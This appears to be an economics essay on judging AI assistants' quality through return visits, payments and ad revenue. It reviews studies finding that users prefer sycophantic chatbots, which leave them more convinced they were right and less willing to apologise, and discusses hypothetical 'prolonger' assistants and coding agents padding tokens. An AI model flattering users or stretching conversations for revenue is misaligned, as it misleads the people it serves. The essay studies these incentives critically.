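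In the live chats, people rated the flattering version's answers 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. They were also 25% more convinced that they had been in the right, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects on people's judgement were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, half of those who had read a flattering reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the rest.

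If intentions to return lead to actual visits, a company that chose between these two versions by return visits would choose the one that left people less willing to make up with their friends. But neither version in the live chats was a good adviser, because each one's position was fixed before the user described the situation. The experiments also had no neutral version for comparison. Cheng and colleagues tried to write neutral replies, but people often read them as agreement. Some of the 13% may therefore come from a dislike of being told off rather than a liking for flattery.

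In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 people to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on. Each person then chatted briefly with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o. One agreed with the user, one stayed impartial, and one raised objections. When asked which version they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the one that agreed with them, compared with the one third expected by chance.

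People who picked the most popular version were more likely to say that it understood them best than those who picked either alternative, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenger more often said that it gave the most objective advice. If people make the same choice in daily life, many of their visits will be evidence that they felt understood, but little evidence that their problems were solved. However, the conversations lasted only three exchanges, so nobody had time to try the advice. Also, 227 of the 500 people preferred one of the other versions.

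Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found no preference for a more sycophantic chatbot. About 1,500 people made decisions such as how much money to invest or give away, and discussed some of them with a chatbot first. The standard chatbot was already sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised supporting the way the user was leaning. In a more sycophantic version, the share was 77%. After each chat, people said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a future conversation, and for 1% of participants the researchers acted on one of these answers.

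People were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the more sycophantic version again, but the difference was only marginally significant. They also found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable. The difference between models was larger, with people 5.6 points more likely to choose GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o.

These results are compatible because the experiments compared different amounts of flattery. People in Cheng's experiments preferred agreement to condemnation, and most of those in Ibrahim's preferred it to neutrality or challenge. Conlon and Schwardmann started from roughly the amount of flattery that current assistants provide and found no demand for more. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that increasing warmth beyond a moderate level brought no further benefit. The topic may also matter, since people probably care more about being told they treated a friend well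 than that they divided $3 well.

Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that market forces are not pushing assistants towards more sycophancy. That seems right, but if most users prefer a flatterer to a neutral adviser, those forces don't push companies to reduce sycophancy either.

### From intentions to visits

These experiments mostly record what people say they would do, and a 13% higher score on a seven-point scale does not mean 13% more visits. People also have many reasons not to follow through. In the trial that compared a companion chatbot with word games, few chatbot users reported going back.

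Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested whether people's willingness to return depends on how good they found the support. Across three experiments, they asked 1,951 people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with a human or an AI. In two of the experiments, they then assigned each person a partner at random for a five-minute chat, so some people didn't get the partner they wanted. Only people who had chosen the AI rated its support above a human's, but talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time whether or not they had wanted it.

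In a 28-day study of 981 people that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, daily conversations with an AI shifted participants' preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

People can therefore become more willing to return even if they don't think the AI supported them better than a human would. They may do so without being attached to it. Before the chat, participants on average expected less emotional support from an AI than from a human, and people who expected little and got decent support have a sensible reason to try again.

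The Character.AI survey in *Living with AI Companions* comes closer to measuring actual return visits, because its participants decided for themselves whether to keep using the app. Those who had used it mainly for companionship, or had confided in it most, were no more likely than others to stay, although they should have been if attachment keeps people coming back. Intensive early use did predict staying, but that could reflect habit as easily as attachment.

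Attachment may instead affect how much people use a chatbot if they stay. People who used the app mainly for companionship at the start reported more intensive use a year later. Among the 331 who stayed, the number who described their relationship with chatbots at least partly in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. The survey relied on self-reports rather than logged visits, and 743 of the original 1,182 participants did not answer the second round. If those who had quit were less likely to reply, the true share who stayed would be lower than the reported three-quarters.

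Chat logs record actual returns. Moore and colleagues studied the logs of people who had about 250 conversations each on average, but they analysed how long each conversation lasted rather than why people came back. Some other users paid to keep access to GPT-4o (see the next section).

### Coming back to feel understood

Feeling understood may itself be a benefit, and a user might, on reflection, fully endorse returning for it. Many people also have a good reason to confide in an AI. Participants in the experiments by Shi and colleagues expected an AI to judge them less than a human would, and that expectation was one of the two strongest predictors of whether they chose the AI.

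Ibrahim and colleagues examined this benefit in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Most of them discussed personal dilemmas with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI in 12 sessions, while a control group had no AI. People who used the flattering AI felt more understood than people who used the neutral one, and the feeling grew over the three weeks. They also found the conversations more helpful and felt better after them. Kirk and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the feeling of being understood declined over a month. The two teams used different models and questions, and half of Kirk's participants were debating policy, so it is unclear whether this benefit usually lasts.

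The benefit did not carry over into the rest of people's lives. Those who used the flattering version felt no more understood by other people, and they were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than users of the neutral version (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent just as much time with others, but became almost as inclined to ask the AI for advice as to ask close friends and family. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding raises the standard by which people judge their friends. The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

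For a lonely person, the alternative to a chatbot may be an evening with no conversation, so a return visit can be a reasonable choice even when a good friend would be better. But Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects on the study's main outcomes, including the shift towards asking the AI for advice, depended on the strength of people's social ties. That offers some reassurance that lonely users aren't especially vulnerable. It also means a company can't assume its most attached users have nobody else to talk to.

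It also matters whether the visits relieve or prolong loneliness. In the Character.AI survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, and that difference accounted for much of the link between heavy use and lower well-being. Chatbot use may have replaced time with friends, or people may have turned to chatbots because their friends had moved away, in which case the chatbots might be helping.

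## What paying for an assistant shows about its quality

Using a free chatbot takes only time, which lonely or bored people may have plenty of. Paying for a subscription seems to be stronger evidence that an assistant is worth having, because the subscriber could have spent the money on something else. But a $20 payment doesn't show how much the subscriber values the assistant, since it can come from someone who would have paid $300, someone who would have paid at most $21, or someone who has forgotten they are subscribed.

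### What a $20 payment reveals

Willingness to pay, the most a person would pay to have the assistant, can be far above the price. Suppose four people could each subscribe for $20 a month:

| Person | Most they would pay per month | What the company records |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | $15 | No payment |
| Ben | $22 | $20 |
| Chloe | $60 | $20 |
| Dev | $300 | $20 |

The company sees three identical payments that add up to $60, although the three subscribers would have paid up to $382 in total. Each payment shows only that the subscription was worth at least $20 to the person who bought it. To learn more, the company would have to change the price. At $25 Ben would cancel, which would show that the most he would pay is between $20 and $25, but Chloe and Dev would both keep paying, so the company still couldn't tell which of them valued the subscription more.

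Ana's decision not to pay is even less informative, because she can use the free version. If the free version is worth $100 a month to her and the paid version is worth $115, she won't pay $20 a month for an extra $15 of value. She may get more out of the assistant than Chloe does, but she doesn't appear in the payment records.

Price alone is a weak measure of an assistant's quality. Marginal Revolution's *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (2026) quotes Furman as saying that OpenAI introduced its $20 subscription three years earlier and many competitors matched it. The price had not changed since, although the product had improved substantially.

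Willingness to accept, the least money a person would take to give up the assistant for a set time, is usually higher than willingness to pay. People can't pay more than they have, and they tend to mind losing something more than they enjoy gaining it. A student with $30 to spare each month can't pay $200 for an assistant, but might well refuse $200 to go without it during exams.

When people first subscribe, they are predicting how good the assistant will be, often from an advert or a friend's recommendation. By the first renewal, they have used it for a month, so renewing should be better evidence of its quality, provided that they actually decided to renew.

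### The case for payment

The main advantage of payment as a measure of quality is that it costs the user money. People will use a free assistant for anything that seems slightly better than what they would otherwise be doing, but they have little reason to pay for conversations they don't value.

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the two 20-item sessions look identical in a log of time spent, but payment could distinguish them. Users who know what their visits are worth would pay up to 20 points a session for the version that stays interesting and nothing for the one that is merely hard to stop using.

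People also usually decide whether to subscribe when they are not absorbed in a conversation. In the model's terms, their thoughtful side is more likely to control that decision than the decision to continue a conversation.

### How many people pay, and for how long

*Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) uses anonymised card records to measure how many Americans pay for an assistant and for how long. The data cover 174 million consumers and 114 billion transactions between January 2021 and April 2026. In April 2026, only 2.9% of consumers paid for at least one service from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI (which makes Grok); 2.4% paid OpenAI and 0.5% paid Anthropic. Nearly all who paid had basic plans costing $30 a month or less.

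Between 20% and 45% of customers were still paying the same provider a year later, depending on the provider. A Chinese news report on the study, IT之家's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026), puts annual retention at about 45% for OpenAI, 33% for xAI, 30% for Anthropic and 25% for Google, compared with nearly 70% for Netflix and Spotify. Its lowest figure is 25%, while the paper's is 20%, so these numbers are best treated as approximate.

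The same report gives OpenAI's one-month retention as 77%, so 23% of new subscribers left within a month. The rest then left at an average rate of about 5% a month. This supports treating a first purchase as weaker evidence of quality than a renewal, since nearly a quarter of buyers apparently changed their minds after trying the product.

The card data have gaps. Nordqvist (2026), in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear*, explains that the main analysis covers 82 million consumers, because the researchers kept only months in which a person made at least 20 transactions. The analysis leaves out free users and subscriptions bought by employers. Some people who seem to have cancelled may have changed how they pay. Card records also don't show why people cancelled or how satisfied they were. Two of the researchers advise Fiserv, the payments company whose data they used,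 and one of them does paid consulting for it.

### Why people cancel a good assistant

Egan and colleagues found that switching between providers rises around major model releases. According to IT之家, the share of users who moved to OpenAI or Anthropic from a rival, or resubscribed, rose by about 25% in the month one of them released a stronger model. Faisal (2026), in *Harvard Study*, reports that Anthropic's share of buyers tripled between January and April 2026, after it released Claude 4.6. Software developers switch quickly too. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) studied three releases on OpenRouter and found that people took up the improved models fast, with demand settling within a few weeks.

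Whether a user pays for an assistant depends on how good it is compared with its rivals. Suppose one assistant is worth $100 a month to a user, a rival is worth $95, and both cost $20. The user subscribes to the first but would switch if its price rose above $25. If the rival then releases a model worth $101 at the same price, the user cancels the first assistant even though it is as good as before.

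Egan and colleagues estimated that subscribers are very sensitive to price. IT之家 reports their estimate as an elasticity of −4.6, meaning that a 10% price rise would lose a company about 46% of its paying users. At that rate, a company with 1,000 subscribers that raised its monthly price from $20 to $22 would keep 540, and its monthly revenue would fall from $20,000 to $11,880. The estimate comes from a model of demand, and prices have been so stable that there are few real increases to check it against.

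If it is roughly right, almost half of subscribers think their subscription is worth at most $2 a month more than its price. They could still get more than $22 of benefit from AI. In the example above, the user gets $100 of benefit from the first assistant but won't pay more than $25 for it, because the rival is nearly as good. Egan and colleagues found that people vary a lot in how much they value AI in general, but have much weaker preferences between providers.

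Some cancellations may also come from people who no longer need several assistants. A lawyer quoted in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) compares advanced users to mechanics who own more than one type of screwdriver. Egan and colleagues found that paying for several services is common, but less so now that each provider's models can do more. Cancellation records look the same whether a subscriber dropped one of two good assistants for this reason or was disappointed.

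Competing assistants are less of a problem in an A/B test, because both groups can choose from the same ones. But only about half of monthly subscribers come up for renewal during a two-week test, and free users have no subscription to renew.

### What people would take to give up AI

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) measured willingness to accept in *What is Generative AI Worth?* to find out how much AI is worth to people who don't pay for it. In March 2026, they asked 1,908 American users whether they would give up all AI tools, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for a month in exchange for money. Each person got one offer, drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500.

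One yes or no can't reveal the lowest sum an individual would take. But because the offers were random, the researchers could estimate how the share of people who accept rises with the amount. They fitted this curve, where p is the offer in dollars:

Share who accept = 1 / (1 + e^(−(α + β ln p)))

α and β are the values that best fit the answers. The median willingness to accept, the offer that half of users would take, is e^(−α/β). The average is the area from $0 to $500 under the curve showing the share of users who refuse each offer.

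The median was $11.48 a month and the average was $124.50. Those two numbers are enough to reconstruct the curve approximately:

| Offer to give up AI for a month | Estimated share who would refuse |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 18% |

The average is more than ten times the median because a minority of people value AI very highly. About two-thirds of the $124.50 comes from the part of the curve above $100, an amount most users would accept. In the survey, only 12% refused $500, so the curve may be too high at that end. However, the calculation lowers the average by ignoring any value above $500 for people who would have held out for more.

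By this estimate, 44% of users would turn down $20 to go without AI for a month, but far fewer pay $20 for it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a figure of 56% for the share of American adults who use generative AI. Combined with the 2.9% in the card data, that suggests only about one user in 20 pays with their own card. The populations don't match exactly, and 26% of the people in the survey had a paid subscription, including those whose employer paid. Even so, most users don't appear in payment data, and many of them value AI at more than a subscription costs.

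Valuations have also risen. In July 2025, the average valuation was $98 and the median was about $3 (the paper gives both $3.39 and $2.27). Multiplying the averages by the number of users gives a total benefit to American users of $116 billion a year in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026. Consumers worldwide spent an estimated $14.2 billion on these tools in 2025, so revenue is only a small fraction of what people say AI is worth to them.

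How often people used AI was the strongest predictor of how much money they wanted for giving it up. After allowing for other differences, regular users had a median valuation $36.90 a month higher than infrequent users. Using AI for work added $9.10, and having a paid subscription added $2.90. So a company that already knows how often someone uses AI learns little more about how much they value it from the fact that they pay for it.

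That gives some support to counting visits, but it doesn't explain why frequent users want more money. AI may help them more, or they may find it harder to do without. Brynjolfsson and colleagues state that they do not account for digital addiction or for expertise that people gain or lose.

The offers were also hypothetical, and people may be more willing to refuse $200 when the money isn't real. The question covered every AI tool at once, so the answers can't show which assistant is best. Valuations did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

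### Forgotten renewals

Charging money discourages idle visits, but people can keep paying out of inertia because a subscription renews unless they cancel it. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) measures how often this happens by using payment card replacements. When a bank replaces a card that has expired or been lost, the customer usually has to enter the new details with each subscription service, and the subscription is cancelled if they do nothing.

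The researchers followed customers of ten American subscription services, including entertainment, newspapers and home security, between 2017 and 2021. The share of original subscribers who remained fell by 2 percentage points in a typical month, but by 8 points a month around the time their card was replaced. Their use of the new cards for groceries and petrol recovered fully, so the drop doesn't seem to come from people abandoning the card.

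Einav and colleagues considered two explanations for subscribers' inertia. The first is that people don't think about their subscriptions in most months. In that case, the data imply that subscribers make an active choice in 18% of months on average, with a range from about 4% to 50% across services. The second is that people do think about their subscriptions every month but find cancelling a nuisance. Inertia raised revenue by 87% under the first explanation and by 120% under the second. The researchers think inattention is probably the bigger factor, but they can't separate the two with their data.

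An AI subscriber with average attention who stopped finding the assistant worth $20 would make between four and five more payments, or about $91 in total. During that time, the company would count them as a retained customer.

Inattention may be a smaller problem for AI. AI subscribers leave much faster than Netflix subscribers, which suggests that many of them do notice the charge. The effect of inattention also varied widely across the ten services. Without it, affected customers' average subscription would have fallen from 14.2 months to 3.9 at one service and from 23.8 to 20.4 at another. An AI company can also check whether its subscribers still use the product. If someone has renewed three times without sending a message, the company shouldn't treat those renewals as a sign of quality.

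People also pay for services they intend to use more than they do. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), DellaVigna and Malmendier studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who chose a contract with a monthly fee of more than $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, paying over $17 a visit when they could have bought a pass for $10 a visit. DellaVigna and Malmendier also report that members expected to go 9.5 times a month but went 4.17 times, and that people who cancelled waited more than two full months after their last visit.

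The researchers' favoured explanation is that people are overconfident about their future self-control. They warn against inferring what people want from the contracts they choose, since anyone who looked only at the contracts would have concluded that members went at least twice a week. Similarly, someone who subscribes to an assistant in January to learn Spanish may be overestimating how much they will still use it in March.

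### When giving it up hurts

Some people use an assistant constantly and would pay a lot to keep it because they can't easily stop. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) defines addiction as habit formation, where using a product today increases the desire to use it tomorrow, combined with a self-control problem, where people use it more than they would have chosen in advance.

In a 2020 experiment, an app recorded how much time about 2,000 American adults spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some participants received $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks, and they cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. This suggests the apps were habit-forming, because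 otherwise use should have returned to normal as soon as the payments ended.

To test self-control, the researchers let another randomly chosen group set daily limits that blocked an app once time ran out. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but 78% set ones that restricted them, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants used the apps for hours every day, yet on average they would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

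Allcott and colleagues estimate from these results that self-control problems cause 31% of the time people spend on the apps. The figure depends on their model and applies to social media, not AI assistants. Habit formation can also be harmless or good for people, such as when it reflects learning.

Dependence on an assistant raises willingness to accept, the payment a user would require to give it up. Suppose one assistant gives a user $30 worth of help a month and would be easy to drop. The user would want $30 to give it up for a month. A second assistant gives only $10 worth of help, but the user is so attached to it that a month without it would also cause $40 worth of distress. The user would want $50 to give that one up for a month, so it looks better by this measure even though it helps less.

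A company that suddenly removed the second assistant would hurt its user, but the user would be distressed only because they had become attached to it. Willingness to accept measures how much someone would lose if the assistant disappeared now, which can be much more than they gained by starting to use it. Kirk and colleagues found that people came to want their chatbot more as they enjoyed it less, and this wanting could also raise willingness to accept.

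A product can cause some overuse and still be valuable. The policy brief *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) estimates that self-control problems cost each social media user $4.62 over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. It also cites estimates that a single platform benefits its users by $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. A high valuation therefore proves neither that users are addicted nor that all their use is good for them.

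OpenAI's GPT-4o shows how hard it is to judge an assistant's quality by whether people pay for it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested. Within days it brought the older model back for paying subscribers. People who had used GPT-4o for free now had to subscribe to keep using it, which in effect tested whether they would pay for it.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Supporters were still campaigning for its return eight months later, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). One of them proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that others could run it, and argued that real-time understanding of people is far more valuable than benchmark scores. Developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API, its paid service for other companies' software,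 but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the end date for that access.

Some subscribers may have had good reasons to prefer GPT-4o. A novelist might have liked its prose, and someone with few friends might have found it kinder than its successor. But GPT-4o was also the model in most of the conversations that Moore and colleagues collected from people who had suffered psychological harm. The payments don't distinguish these subscribers from those who believed that the model loved them. The campaign shows that some users felt the loss deeply, but it doesn't show how many did or whether the model had been good for them.

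### Who can afford to pay

Willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have. A lawyer and a student might each save ten hours a month with an assistant, but the lawyer could easily pay $200 for that while the student might struggle to pay $15. In the card data, people who earned more than $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay for AI as those who earned less than $50,000, but this doesn't mean that AI is 1.7 times as good for the higher earners.

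Random assignment doesn't remove this problem, because an A/B test judged by payments gives no weight to people who don't pay. A new version might save each of 950 free users two hours a month but slightly annoy 50 subscribers, five of whom cancel their $20 monthly plans. The company would lose $100 a month and count the version as a failure, even though it would save free users 1,900 hours a month.

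Willingness to accept should depend less on income than willingness to pay does, since nobody needs money to refuse an offer. In the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, people with higher incomes were somewhat more likely to refuse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers controlled for how people used AI. Income can still matter, because $50 is harder to refuse when someone is short of money.

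### Why the teacher loses its subscriber

Payment deals fairly well with three of the four invented assistants. Suppose that each of the user's 10 monthly problems takes 25 minutes without help, and that the user values their time at 20 cents a minute. The teacher's user has learned to solve six of the problems alone in a minute each, because typing a spreadsheet formula you know is quicker than asking for it. The most the user would pay for each assistant is then the value of the time it saves:

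| Assistant | Minutes per month with it | Minutes per month without it | Most the user would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver | 30 | 250 | $44 |
| Slow solver | 120 | 250 | $26 |
| Teacher | 26 | 106 | $16 |
| Prolonger | 230 | 250 | $4 |

The prolonger ranks last here, though it ranked first on time and visits. The slow solver also drops below the fast solver, as it should. The prolonger would tie with the fast solver at $44 if the user enjoyed its 200 extra minutes as much as what they would otherwise have done.

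The teacher's user spends the least time on problems of anyone in the table, but would pay only $16 a month because they now need the teacher for just four problems. They cancel when the price is $20, and then spend 106 minutes a month on their problems, which is worth $21.20. The fast solver's user spends 30 minutes, worth $6, and pays the $20 subscription, for a total of $26. The user who cancelled is therefore $4.80 a month better off than the one who still subscribes.

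The lessons also took time. If they took five hours longer than the fast solver would have, that time was worth $60, and the user needs about a year to earn it back.

Compared with having no assistant, the lessons save this user $28.80 a month even after the user cancels, or about $346 over a year. Someone who foresaw that might pay a large sum in advance, as people do for driving lessons, so the example doesn't show that people won't pay for teaching. Subscription payments don't reflect the benefit because the user decides each month what further teaching is worth, after already learning most of what is valuable.

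By contrast, an assistant that weakens its user's skills can increase the most they would pay for it. If the fast solver's user gets so out of practice that each problem would take 40 minutes alone instead of 25, that maximum rises from $44 to $74, even though the assistant still solves the same 10 problems in the same 30 minutes.

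## What each way of charging rewards

The fast solver's user would pay up to $44 a month, but the company's revenue depends on how it charges. It can sell a flat subscription, charge for each unit of use, show ads, or take a fee for each problem the assistant solves.

To compare these, suppose that each minute of use costs the company 2 cents to run. It could charge $20 a month, 4 cents a minute, or $1 per solved problem, or it could give the assistant away and earn 5 cents a minute from advertisers. These prices are as invented as the assistants. The monthly profit from one user would be:

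| Assistant | Running cost | Subscription | Metered | Advertising | Per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast solver | $0.60 | $19.40 | $0.60 | $0.90 | $9.40 |
| Slow solver | $2.40 | $17.60 | $2.40 | $3.60 | $7.60 |
| Teacher | $0.40 | $19.60 | $0.40 | $0.60 | $3.60 |
| Prolonger | $4.60 | $15.40 | $4.60 | $6.90 | $5.40 |

The main difference is who pays for an extra minute. With a subscription, the company pays, so it earns the most from the teacher and the fast solver. With metering the user pays, and with advertising the advertisers pay. Both pay more than the minute costs to run, so profit rises with time spent, and the prolonger earns more than seven times as much as the fast solver. With a fee per solved problem, the fast solver earns the most and the teacher the least, because the company earns nothing from the six problems that the teacher's user now handles alone.

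### Renewals can reverse the ranking

A subscriber is worth more than one month's profit. If a subscriber renews each month with probability r, the expected number of payments is 1 + r + r² + …, which equals 1/(1 − r). Suppose the renewal chances are as follows:

| Assistant | Chance of renewing each month | Expected months | Profit per month | Expected total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prolonger | 0.95 | 20 | $15.40 | $308 |
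| Fast solver | 0.90 | 10 | $19.40 | $194 |
| Teacher | 0.80 | 5 | $19.60 | $98 |
| Slow solver | 0.80 | 5 | $17.60 | $88 |

The prolonger moves from last place to first. A flat fee therefore rewards brevity within a month, but it can reward dependence over the whole time a customer subscribes.

The prolonger would lose its lead to the fast solver, though, if its renewal chance fell only slightly, from 95% to below about 92%. The two earn the same when 15.40/(1 − r) = 194, which gives r ≈ 0.921.

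The result depends mostly on the renewal chances, which are guesses. A 95% chance is plausible, since OpenAI's subscribers seem to renew at about that rate on average after their first month. But by the earlier calculation, a user who saw the prolonger's extra minutes as wasted would pay at most $4 a month for it and should cancel a $20 plan at once. The example therefore applies only to a user who keeps subscribing out of attachment, habit or forgetfulness. If the user stays because they enjoy the chats, the extra profit comes from something they value, and the company has done nothing wrong.

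With the same renewal chances, the prolonger would lose its lead if the subscription cost less than $8.60 a month, or if running the assistant cost more than about 4.7 cents a minute. The calculation leaves out the cost of winning customers. If marketing cost $100 per customer, the company would lose $2 on the teacher's user and $12 on the slow solver's.

A company that thinks further ahead could end up with the worse product. A two-week A/B test would capture the prolonger's higher running cost but only some of the renewal decisions, so the fast solver could easily appear more profitable. A company that estimated each customer's value over several years would choose the prolonger.

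Charging per solved problem can still reward prolonging. If people kept using each assistant for as many months as in the table, the prolonger would earn $108 over the customer's lifetime and the fast solver $94, although the prolonger would earn less each month.

### Usage limits on flat plans

In practice, flat-rate plans are rarely unlimited. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) describes the $8 ChatGPT Go plan as expanded access to messages, image creation, file uploads and memory. A plan can also use limits in place of a price. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), people on the free plan can turn ads off if they accept fewer free messages a day.

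Limits protect the company from users who cost more than they pay, but they can also make longer use more profitable. Suppose the $20 plan stops at 150 minutes a month and the next plan costs $40. The prolonger's user hits the limit and upgrades, so the monthly profit from that user rises to $35.40, while the profit from the fast solver's user stays at $19.40. The flat fee then no longer rewards brevity, even within the month. Someone who upgrades may have large jobs to do, in which case the higher price is fair, but the company can't tell the two cases apart from its accounts.

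### Paying for each unit of use

Businesses that build software on top of a model usually pay by the token, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. This seems to reward needlessly long answers only if buyers tolerate them. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) estimated how strongly these buyers respond to price. Their data, from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, cover business use, not people chatting with ChatGPT.

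Simply comparing prices with usage gave an elasticity of −0.55, but this is misleading because better models cost more and also attract more use. Several companies often host the same open-source model at different prices, so comparing those hosts holds the model constant. This gave an elasticity of −1.08, or −1.11 after also allowing for lasting differences between the hosts. At −1.11, a host that raises its price by 10% sells about 10% fewer tokens and loses about 1% of its revenue.

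By this figure, if a model started using twice as many tokens for each task and buyers reacted as they would to a doubled price, they would give it 54% fewer tasks and its revenue would fall by about 7%. If buyers didn't notice the change, its revenue would double. Charging by the token is therefore fairly safe when buyers watch their bills and can go elsewhere, but otherwise it rewards padding.

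The estimate covers only open-source models, because the prices of closed ones hardly differ between hosts. OpenRouter's software often chooses the host itself, partly on price, so some of the apparent price sensitivity may reflect the software's choices rather than buyers'. Switching hosts is also easier for buyers than doing without AI, so Demirer and colleagues expect demand across the whole market to respond much less to price. They argue against a short-run "Jevons paradox", in which cheaper tokens would lead people to spend more on them in total, but leave open the possibility of one over a longer period, as firms find new uses.

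*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also describes overall demand as inelastic, though it found some signs of a Jevons effect among the cheapest models. If demand is inelastic and every model became wordier at once, buyers would have no better alternative and would pay more in total.

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that the average request from coding agents grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October, while prices fell after adjusting for quality. The paper could not establish whether lower prices caused the growth, because some of its estimates of the price effect were positive and others negative. Developers may be giving agents bigger jobs, or the agents may be doing more unnecessary work. A business can find out by comparing its bill with the work completed, but someone asking for advice about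 a marriage would find it harder to judge what the extra tokens achieved.

### Advertising and time spent

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test ads on ChatGPT's free and Go plans. The principles it published at the same time include "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" and a commitment to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. OpenAI also promised that ads would not influence answers or appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics.

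This is a statement of intent, and outsiders can't check it. OpenAI restated its principles when the test began in February, but left the sentence about time spent out of the paragraph on long-term value. The February post refers back to the earlier principles, so the omission isn't a retraction. In March the company reported, without giving figures, that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust.

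How strongly ads reward long conversations depends on what advertisers pay for. At first they paid for each thousand times an ad appeared. The default maximum bid was $60, or 6 cents per appearance, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI opens ChatGPT Ads Manager to all US businesses with CPC bidding*. Even at that price, the company would have to show five ads every six minutes to earn the hypothetical 5 cents a minute.

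Actual revenue suggests that 5 cents a minute is much too high. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts annualized ad sales at $3 billion just after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays. That is $2.50 a year for each of the 1.2 billion weekly users reported in *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). In the example, even the fast solver's user brings in $18 a year. The comparison is crude, because many users see no ads, but it matters for the ranking. If ads earned only 1 cent a minute and each minute still cost 2 cents to run, the company would lose $2.30 a month on the prolonger's user and 30 cents on the fast solver's. An ad-funded company then has a reason to keep conversations short, at least until its ads earn more.

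OpenAI has also moved away from charging each time an ad appears. Its *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026), published in May, announced that advertisers could pay only when someone clicks, and argued that a click can be a meaningful sign that the ad helped. PPC Land reports a suggested starting bid of $3 to $5 per click. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, most campaigns paid per click or used bids aimed at outcomes such as purchases.

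When advertisers pay by the click, the company earns money from chats that lead to clicks, however long they last. Five minutes spent choosing a hotel might earn $3, while an hour of talk about loneliness would earn nothing. Suppose one of the user's 10 problems involves a purchase and leads to a click on one $3 ad. The company makes $2.40 that month from the fast solver and loses $1.60 on the prolonger. The prolonger's extra chats would have to produce two more clicks for it to earn more than the fast solver.

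That makes minutes less valuable to the company but visits more valuable, since the user may want to buy something on each visit. OpenAI's promise covers only time spent. The company could keep that promise and still do everything possible to bring people back each day, and it has said that it tracks whether they return.

The rules about where ads can appear leave the same gap. OpenAI says its guardrails help keep ads out of emotionally vulnerable conversations, and its *Ad policies* counts grief, loneliness and relationship distress as forms of personal vulnerability. This protects people from ads at a bad moment, but if a lonely user comes back every evening for comfort and sometimes asks about headphones, the company still profits from the attachment because it can show ads when the user asks about headphones.

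### Anthropic's case against ads, and the replies

In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic explains its decision to keep ads out of its assistant with the example of a user who can't sleep. An assistant without ads would look into causes such as stress or habits, while one with ads would also have a reason to look for something to sell. Anthropic argues that even ads kept separate from the answers would reward the company for how much time people spend and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. It also argues that advertising incentives tend to expand once a company's revenue targets depend on them.

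The argument about return visits is sound, but it also applies to subscriptions. Anthropic says it earns its money from business contracts and paid subscriptions, and concludes that "Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer". That conclusion is too strong, because a subscription company also earns more from people who can't bring themselves to leave, as the $308 from the prolonger's user shows. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in contrasting itself with OpenAI, as it did in its Super Bowl advertising. It concedes that its choice has tradeoffs, that more transparent or opt-in ads might avoid some of the problems, and that it may have to revisit the decision.

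The most obvious tradeoff is access. AIChief reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accused Anthropic of making an expensive product for "rich people". Altman has an interest in saying so, but free access does help people who can't afford a subscription.

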